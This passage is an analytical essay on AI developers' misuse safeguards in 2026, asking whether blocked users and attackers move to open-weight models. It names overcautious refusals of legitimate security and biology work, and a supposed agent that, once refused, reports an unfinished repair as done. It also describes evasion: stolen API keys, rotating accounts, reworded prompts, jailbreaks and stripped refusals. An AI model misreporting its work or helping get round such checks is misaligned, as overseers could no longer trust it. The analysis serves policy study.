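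The narrower biology classifier of August 2026 mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients, students and doctors. Biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by 85%, but this is not an exact measure of the fall in false positives, because some of the earlier blocks may have been correct. Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests each version missed, but it said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. At least part of the improvement should therefore come from more accurate classification and not just a smaller safety margin.

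Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These researchers still got an answer, so they lost only the difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may be small for a literature summary and large for a difficult experiment.

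### Do blocked users leave?

Most users whom Fable 5 blocks don't have to look for another supplier. Anthropic says its next-most-capable model can answer most of the blocked requests. Famulare's complaint, for example, was about an unwanted switch between two Claude models.

When the older model also refuses, the user can reword the request, find another model or do without. Rewording worked for some of the prompts in the study by Campbell and colleagues, but they point out that an autonomous agent may not be able to reword its requests. An agent that is refused while repairing a system might even report the job as finished and leave the system exposed.

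Hugging Face and Ng's team both used another model for the blocked task. AsiaOne reports that by 21 July, after the block, OpenAI, a closed developer, had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and was helping Hugging Face's staff use OpenAI's models for defence. Ng's team routinely asks agents for security reviews, so it may well send later reviews to open-weight models too. But Ng doesn't say that the team stopped using Claude Code or Codex for other work. The engineer at ./techtipsy had run into the safeguards before and was still using Claude Code in November.

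The cases may understate how many customers leave, because people who cancel a subscription usually don't write about it, but Hugging Face and Ng had reasons to publicise their use of open models. Both also had the skills to set up an alternative quickly. A small company without those skills might have had to do without the analysis.

The closed developer loses little revenue from routing only if the limit blocks a small part of a customer's work. Nearly all of a security company's requests to a model might be about security. If a classifier blocked 82% of those, as in the example with the wide margin, the company would have to route most of its work to another model, and the closed developer would lose most of its revenue from that customer.

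Switching to an open-weight model works only if that model can do the task. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse Hugging Face's log. But a defender looking for flaws that only the most capable closed models can find has no open-weight substitute and needs the closed developer's permission.

A team that follows Hugging Face's advice will have an open-weight model ready before the next refusal, and may start using it for ordinary work too because it is cheaper.

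## Do people who intend harm move to models without limits?

Most of the attackers Anthropic and Google described in 2025 and 2026 used closed models, often through stolen or disposable accounts. So not everyone who intends harm switches as soon as a free alternative exists. But each company mainly sees misuse of its own products, so nobody knows what share of attackers has moved. Most of the cases also date from before open-weight models became good at building exploits.

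### The displacement argument

One argument is that if a free substitute refuses no requests, a safety limit inconveniences law-abiding users without making anyone else less dangerous. This assumes what criminologists call displacement, in which offenders who find one target or method blocked turn to another.

How much displacement matters depends on a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what other tools already allow. Suppose a limit blocks a group of people who intend harm. Let *d* be the share of them who move to a substitute, and *h* the harm they do with it, as a fraction of what they would have done with the closed model. The limit then prevents this share of the harm:

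1 − *d* × *h*

If a limit blocks 100 people and 60 of them move to a substitute that lets them do half as much harm, the limit prevents 70% of the harm. If the substitute later matches the closed model, the limit still prevents 40%, because 40 people never moved. The limit prevents nothing only if everyone moves and can do as much harm with the substitute.

Some developers include a comparison with other models in their risk ratings. Under the framework in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a "Limited" cyber rating means a model doesn't materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". In Irregular's tests, Beam was roughly level with those models. Such a rule could allow the gradual build-up that Bengio and colleagues warn about. If each of eight releases lets attackers do 10% more harm than the one before, the harm more than doubles.

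Researchers can use an uplift trial to estimate the harm a model adds. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains, they give one group of people a model and compare the results with those of a control group that doesn't have it. To test the displacement argument, they would have to give the control group the best open-weight model, not only a search engine. If that group did as well as the group with the closed model, blocking the task in the closed model would achieve little.

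### How open-weight models handle harmful requests

GLM-5.2 refuses some harmful requests, but mostly when their harmful purpose is clear. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised aim, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of CAISI's 10 other tasks, which involved building an exploit step by step but had no openly malicious purpose.

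The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. These results are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI, like CAISI in its exploit tasks, didn't state a criminal purpose, which a real attacker has no reason to do either.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking and described its tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

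The safety gap between open and closed models extends beyond Chinese developers. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned a comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Opus was safer than all three.

People who run a downloaded model can also remove its safeguards, so GLM-5.2 may be easier to misuse than CAISI's results show. Many don't need to remove the safeguards themselves because, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with their refusals removed.

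A blocked user may also switch to a more permissive closed model. The research organisation Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can fix a closed model after such a discovery, but until they do, an attacker doesn't need an open-weight one.

The premise of the displacement argument is therefore close to true. There are substitutes that refuse very little, although the best are still weaker than the best closed models. Their existence does not show that attackers use them.

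### Which models attackers used

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds cases up to May from Google's products and its investigations of break-ins. Many of the attackers took extra steps to keep using closed models. Several stole API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software to the developer. The last case in the table is from Google and the others are from Anthropic.

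| Attacker | Activity | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stealing company data and demanding ransom | Keys stolen from victims, including one used for about three weeks |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Breaking into political parties, media and think tanks | Stolen keys for a month |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Stealing data from booking and finance companies, then attacking about 30 AI companies | The attacker's own keys, then victims' keys |
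| An operator in Bangladesh | Mass-producing fake political news | 29 Claude accounts in rotation |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Planning propaganda campaigns | Foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location |
| An espionage group linked to China | Targeting governments in South and Southeast Asia | A tool that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts |

The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. This persistence suggests that the criminal didn't consider open-weight models good enough.

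Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the operators in the Iranian case chose to get around the block even though open-weight models can write propaganda plans in many languages.

These cases don't show how common such choices are. Anthropic picked the most notable ones, and it can't see an attacker who never used Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raised the same problem with an earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, pointing out that skilled attackers may use open models to avoid monitoring. Even if nine out of ten attackers had moved to open-weight models, Anthropic could still have found hundreds of accounts to ban.

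Most of the attackers also got much of what they wanted from Claude, so they had little reason to leave, and their cases can't show what they would have done if Claude had blocked them. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to look for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

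A few cases show how people reacted to a refusal. Claude wouldn't help a Russian operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude refused to help with parts of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, the builder negotiated milder wording. Both kept using Claude for the rest of the work. They may also have taken the refused requests to another model, which Anthropic would not have seen.

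Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, which have much stricter safeguards against it. This would be expected if the safeguards worked, but also if attackers had gone elsewhere. In addition, the public could use Fable 5 for little more than two of the nine months.

### Why attackers stay with closed models

Attackers made some of these choices because the models were more capable than open-weight ones. When the Chinese-speaking group was searching for flaws, the best open-weight models were worse at long attacks. An attacker who wants AI agents to run a whole operation loses most from a model that stalls halfway.

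But ability doesn't explain every case. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts used AI to write malware, and open-weight models can write a good deal of malware too. Google's investigators found that attackers, like everyone else, used AI most often for research and troubleshooting. For those tasks, a familiar product that works immediately may be worth the risk of losing an account.

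Price matters less to criminals who use closed models with stolen API keys than to paying customers, because the victim pays the bill. The requests also appear to come from the victim. Criminals who don't want to use the model themselves can sell the keys.

Attackers who can't run a large open-weight model themselves can pay a company to host it or take over somebody else's machine. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that hijacks exposed AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. If the hijacked model is open-weight and runs on a company's own server, the attacker gets free computing power, and no closed-model developer monitors what they do with the model.

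Downloading a model from a stranger carries a risk. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that researchers scanned 3.27 million public collections of model files and found five "uncensored" models rigged to infect their users' computers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. Three had "cyber" in their names, which suggests that their makers hoped to attract hackers. But traps like these are too rare to deter many people.

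Most of these reasons could weaken quickly. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, just as the weights of the more capable GLM-5.3 were due. The attackers in those cases would have lost more capability by switching to an open-weight model than they would have by the autumn.

### Did banned state hackers move to their own models?

Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, claims that after developers banned state-sponsored attackers, the attackers "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". It does not name a group, give a date or cite a source.

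Google's findings, however, suggest that at least some attackers return to the same developers under new names after a ban. Google describes professional tools that create accounts in bulk, spread requests among them and hide where the requests come from. One group linked to China tried to use a program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Attackers who had settled on their own models would have little need for such tools.

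Criminals' descriptions of their tools can be misleading. The sellers of Xanthorox, an underground hacking toolkit, advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Anyone who believed the advertisement would have wrongly counted Xanthorox's customers as having left closed models.

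There is some evidence of interest in open-weight models. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking, according to Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first AI-enabled malware in active operations. One example was a program that Russian military hackers used in Ukraine, which got its commands from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The hackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service rather than hosting it themselves, and nothing suggests that they used it because of a ban.

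Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It inferred this from the style of the code. Google thought the model probably wasn't Gemini but didn't identify another, so it could have been an open-weight model. Cisco Talos may be right about some groups, but the public evidence doesn't show that its claim is true of banned attackers in general. To check the claim, investigators would have to follow particular groups after a ban, for example by recovering model files from seized computers.

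### Displacement in other markets

Other markets also have limits that only some suppliers impose. Since 2023, many American states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Some large sites complied or blocked visitors from those states, while others ignored the laws.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied Google searches in these states. For each state with a law, they combined states without one to match its earlier search pattern, then measured how the two diverged. They repeated the analysis under many different assumptions. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

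The first two percentages have different starting points, so they don't show that one site's gain nearly offset the other's loss. If both sites began with 100 searches, the first lost 51 and the second gained 48. If the second site began with only 50, it gained 24, less than half of the first site's loss. Lang and colleagues conclude that users adapted mainly by moving to sites without checks, but that total use probably fell.

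The case resembles AI in that a supplier without the limit was free and easy to find. But the second site was about as good as the first, whereas an open-weight model may be unable to do what an attacker wants, so attackers have less to gain by moving. They may still be more likely to move, because a ransomware gang is more determined than most people looking for pornography. The study measured searches rather than visits, and it couldn't separate the minors whom the laws were meant to protect from adults who didn't want to show an identity document.

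Research on crime gives more reason for optimism. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for instance to a nearby street, another time of day or another type of target. It had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had taken any measures. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison of overall gains and losses, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

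These figures are shares of observations, so they don't mean that 26% of the crimes moved. Evaluators can also miss displacement to places or types of crime they didn't examine. Displacement is likely to be greater for AI than for burglary, because a burglar who finds a street well protected has to travel to another one and learn its risks, while a hacker can reach an open-weight model from the same desk. Both fields show that how many people will use a substitute has to be measured and can't be inferred from its existence.

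### What an imperfect limit can still do

Even if some attackers switch to other models, a limit still helps if it stops people who are unskilled, impulsive or only mildly motivated, because they are the least likely to look for another model after a refusal. These people can do more harm now that AI can supply skills they lack. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report worked alone and used tens of millions of stolen records to build a searchable website that exposed members of a political movement by name. Anthropic believes campaigns like this would have required a team a year or so earlier.

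Using an open-weight model through a host takes hardly more skill than using Claude, which weakens this defence. The defence works best against people who act on a passing impulse, but threat reports provide little evidence about them because someone who gives up after one refusal leaves no campaign for investigators to describe.

A closed model also lets its developer keep records. The Iranian operators hid their location but repeatedly mentioned their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude, which helped Anthropic identify them. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent fake news sites to a single account and a French advertising agency. Because attackers use Claude to plan and build their operations, Anthropic can sometimes stop a campaign before it gains an audience. It can also share what it learns with other companies and the authorities.

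A developer's records can also mislead investigators, because requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the key's owner. The records end when the attacker leaves, so a developer may have to choose between blocking people and watching them. A strict limit may deprive investigators of information while preventing little harm if an open-weight model can already do the task. When no open-weight model can do it, the attacker has less reason to leave, so blocking the request loses less information.

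### One capable group

Critics reply that a limit should be judged by how much harm it prevents, not how many people it stops, because a few groups can do most of the damage. Suppose that 99 attackers would each do one unit of harm and a hundredth would do 1,000. A limit stops the first 99, but the hundredth moves to an open-weight model and does 900 units of harm. The limit has stopped 99% of the attackers but prevented only 18% of the harm. If all 100 had been equally dangerous, it would have prevented over 99% of the harm.

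The most capable groups are best able to switch to models without limits. The Russian espionage operation in Anthropic's report, which the company links to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware until they couldn't detect it. A group that can set up such a system can probably run its own model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

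The strength of this reply depends on the type of harm. Fraud and fake news come from many people who each do a small amount of damage, so a limit that discourages most of them prevents most of the harm, even if the best-organised groups switch to open-weight models. But one successful attack on a power grid or release of a pathogen could do more harm than everything else the limit prevents. For these attacks, the number of people who give up matters little, and the limit protects only while the open-weight models available to the most capable group fall well short of what the attack requires.

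## How have developers changed their limits under this pressure?

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some limits and tightened others. They let more vetted security workers past their filters, and Anthropic began to allow previously blocked searches for software flaws. Both companies also put stricter safeguards on their newest models, and in November Anthropic paused the general release of new models. When they loosened a limit, they cited customer complaints or the needs of defenders, not competition from open-weight models.

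### Tying a limit to what other models can do

Fable 5's rule on vulnerability searches depends on what Anthropic's competitors can do. The rule blocks only what Anthropic calls "high-uplift" finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't. Anthropic reasoned that if many models can already find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that somebody can fix it.

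Anthropic applied the same idea to jailbreaks in a draft severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A jailbreak that scores zero for gain over existing tools is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

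Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same finding today would rate CJS-0.

A limit built this way depends on the gap between Anthropic's model and the best widely available rival. Suppose Fable 5 can find 100 flaws in a program and the rival can find 60 of them. Anthropic would block searches for the other 40. If a new open-weight model could find 85, Anthropic would block searches for only 15. If Anthropic then released a model that could find 150, it would block searches for 65. The limit shrinks only while rivals improve faster than Anthropic does.

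Whether that counts as erosion depends on who else uses the ability. In the earlier example of displacement, the limit still prevented 40% of the harm after an open-weight model had caught up, because some would-be attackers never switched. A developer that drops a limit as soon as a substitute catches up loses that remaining protection. The loss may be justified for vulnerability finding, because defenders need the same searches every day, but not for ransomware, which hardly any legitimate customer needs help writing. Anthropic seems to make roughly this distinction. It blocks ransomware and automatic exploit writing regardless of what other models can do, and compares Fable 5 with its rivals only for vulnerability finding.

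The phrase "widely available" is the weak point because it covers closed models on general sale as well as open-weight ones. Anthropic could allow a task because an OpenAI model does it, and OpenAI could then allow a slightly harder one because Claude nearly does it. Limits could gradually loosen this way without any open-weight model being involved, much like the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues describe. Comparing only with open-weight models would avoid this problem, since a closed developer can restore a limit it has dropped but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

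### Sorting customers by verification

Both companies have expanded verified access to their models' cyber abilities. Security professionals, who have the most reason to send work to an open-weight model, now face fewer blocks, while the limits remain for everyone else.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* began as a single free scheme for its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded it to three tiers and added the newest Mythos models, which are Fable models with looser safeguards.

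| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations that can document their testing work | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | 25 |

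Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose.

Anthropic already classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, so Defense Access partly makes up for false positives. Anthropic warns that approved users still get some false positives.

The scheme leaves out several groups of legitimate users. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, no matter how skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and recent proof of client work. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells, and it can't yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the unlocked model themselves. Most participants also have to let Anthropic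 retain their data.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed decisions on Red Team Access. Two days is shorter than the wait that the engineer at ./techtipsy complained about, but a company that applies during a break-in would still be better off with an open-weight model.

Many of the conditions concern account security. Several attackers in Anthropic's threat report used stolen API keys, and a key stolen from a verified customer would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Defense Access customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

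OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to more people early on. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI added tiers to the programme and offered the most thoroughly verified users a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer classifier refusals. It still restricts requests that could lead to real-world harm.

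In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red also allows offensive work (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Only Red members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained for security tasks (McCann, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*). Many defenders had previously been getting high refusal rates from all the leading models (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*).

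Biologists have had to wait longer. In September Anthropic enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, and promised to open it to more scientists.

Anthropic also sells some restricted abilities inside a finished product. Mythos has powered Claude Security since August, when Anthropic announced the change in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the stronger model but can't direct it freely.

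These schemes give developers a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, and so which security firms have an advantage. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm whose business depends on one ability may value an open-weight model, even a weaker one, because nobody can take it away.

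### What the safety frameworks say about careless rivals

Both companies publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Each also covers the possibility that a competitor will be less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to lower the level of safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

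OpenAI's promise to stay more protective requires little when the rival's model is open-weight, because users can remove that model's safeguards and almost any filter is an improvement. The condition about overall risk matters more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release could influence a decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

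It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. The company would have to publicly acknowledge using it, and when it made statements about its Astra model in August and September 2026, it announced stronger safeguards.

Some of Anthropic's safety promises depend on what its rivals do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if the company has a clear lead in "highly capable" models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. The policy makes no such promise if a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures, which is the situation a near-frontier open-weight model would create.

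None of this applies to today's cybersecurity classifiers. "Highly capable" refers to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy lists four danger thresholds, none specifically about cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections regardless of what other companies do. The policy commits Anthropic to the least in cybersecurity, where the evidence of open-weight competition is strongest.

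Until February 2026, the policy also committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. According to the July 2026 version, this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic weakened the commitment before it had met the problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but favours honesty about constraints over promises a company wouldn't keep.

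The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as a justification without explanation. If it considers industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must both approve.

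### Sacks's argument and the replies

When David Sacks said America shouldn't limit its models on tasks Chinese models already handle, he cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) traces the claim to one developer, who put the cost at $250, and notes that costs are hard to compare without knowing exactly what work the model did. Andrew Ng endorsed Sacks's argument in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), though he would keep refusals for clearly criminal acts and for detailed instructions on harming oneself or others.

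Anthropic and Sacks disagree less about this example than it seems. Anthropic classes fixing known flaws as benign, so if Claude refused to fix the bugs, the refusal was probably a false positive. Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities also comes close to what Sacks wants. Their main dispute is over tasks that Chinese models do less well. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. By that estimate, American models have some abilities that Chinese ones will lack for months, and his argument gives no reason to unblock those. He also doesn't account for attackers who keep using closed models even when an open-weight one would do.

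Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has answered the broader objection that caution helps China. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a fair defence of limits on the newest abilities, but it doesn't justify a filter that blocks work any free model can do.

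### Loosening limits for everyone

The clearest loosening of limits came in early September, when Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the model is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still redirects several dual-use tasks, including penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs, to its Opus models.

Anthropic said Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop comes from better classification, and part comes from allowing vulnerability searches. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been triggered by these searches, for example, allowing them would cut interventions by 40% even if the classifier got no more accurate.

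Anthropic announced no exception for flaws that other models can't find, so it appears to have gone further than its original rule required. The weights of GLM-5.3, a strong model for finding and exploiting flaws, were due at about the same time. That release alone would have justified allowing many more searches under the original rule. But Anthropic attributed the changes to customer feedback about price, data retention and safeguards, and did not mention open-weight rivals. OpenAI had also given verified defenders a more permissive model in August. The timing is consistent with a response to GLM-5.3, to customers or to OpenAI.

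Anthropic relaxed its data rules in the same release. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system lets companies keep the data used to detect misuse in cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff carry out any human review. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without data retention until the system was ready. These changes weaken one of the main reasons to run an open-weight model privately, but Anthropic now has to rely on customers to investigate suspicious activity.

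Vocal customers can evidently get a developer to change its limits faster than a gradual loss of business can. One of Anthropic's fastest changes, to Fable 5, had little to do with cheap models. Fable 5 launched in June with safeguards that made it less useful for developing advanced language models. The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, gave the reason as concern about accelerating AI development. AI researchers were furious, and Anthropic adjusted the policy within days, Futurism reported.

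### Tightening limits on new abilities

OpenAI tightened its limits in the same weeks that Zhipu was preparing to release GLM-5.3. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, making it the first OpenAI model to receive the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

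OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber tools and warned ordinary customers that its safeguards would sometimes flag harmless work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI accepted these interruptions even though they gave customers a new reason to try other products. Customers who wanted Astra for its greater ability probably had no equally good open-weight substitute.

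Competition from copied models led Anthropic to add a limit. It gave Fable 5.1 stronger defences against distillation because a competitor could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Customers with new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, which is a known way to extract that reasoning for training. The change will eventually break the software of a few legitimate customers.

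On 30 November Anthropic went much further. It paused the general release of new advanced models until it had better filters against misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said he was ready to wait longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). According to Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), no particular incident prompted the training delay.

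The pause is strong evidence against the claim that competition forces every developer to drop its limits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days and that its shares rose on the news. One day's trading proves little, but investors clearly didn't treat the announcement as a disaster. Anthropic can also keep selling Fable 5.2, so the pause will cost it little until a competitor releases something better.

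If the training delay pushes the next release back by six weeks and open-weight developers keep their pace, the delay will use up roughly a fifth to a third of a four-to-seven-month lead over them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also raise standards. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders sometimes force it to act. Nolan notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community,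 so Anthropic was under pressure from them too.

### Pressure from the government

Developers would face pressure over their limits even without open-weight models. In early 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the US Defense Department over the terms for using its models. *The Day After Mythos* recounts that the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can keep a company out of defence contracts. Anthropic's potential replacements were other closed developers.

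Like any customer, the Defense Department could switch suppliers, but it could also make the supplier less attractive to other customers. The dispute was over contract terms, and a competitor with a closed model can match or beat those as easily as it can a price. Having the best model doesn't protect a developer in such a dispute if several closed models are good enough for the job.

Another part of the government, the Commerce Department, intervened because safeguards were too weak. It issued an order on 12 June after the discovery of a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's statement in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone to comply. Weak safeguards therefore threatened Anthropic's revenue for a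 few weeks that summer.

### Changes to limits in 2026

In 2026, developers mostly loosened limits for verified customers or for work that open-weight models could already do fairly well, and mostly tightened them for new abilities. This pattern would look the same whether developers were giving up limits where substitutes existed or only trying to help defenders. Their stated reasons can't settle the question, because few companies would admit that a cheaper rival had forced them to relax a safety measure.

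| Date | Limit | Direction | Stated reason | Does the reason name open-weight competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Loosened | One company can't control the industry's risk alone | No, only other AI developers in general |
| April | OpenAI's cyber limits for verified users | Loosened | Defenders need better tools | No |
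| June | Fable 5's limits on AI development work | Adjusted after complaints | Researchers' objections, according to Futurism | No |
| July | Fable 5's cyber classifier | Tightened | Amazon researchers had found a way around it | No, though Anthropic tested an open-weight model for comparison |
| July | Fable 5's rule on finding vulnerabilities, as Anthropic published it | Tied to rivals' abilities | Defenders should be able to find what other models can find | Indirectly, as "other widely available models" |
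| August | OpenAI's cyber limits for Daybreak members | Loosened | Companies must prepare for autonomous attacks | No |
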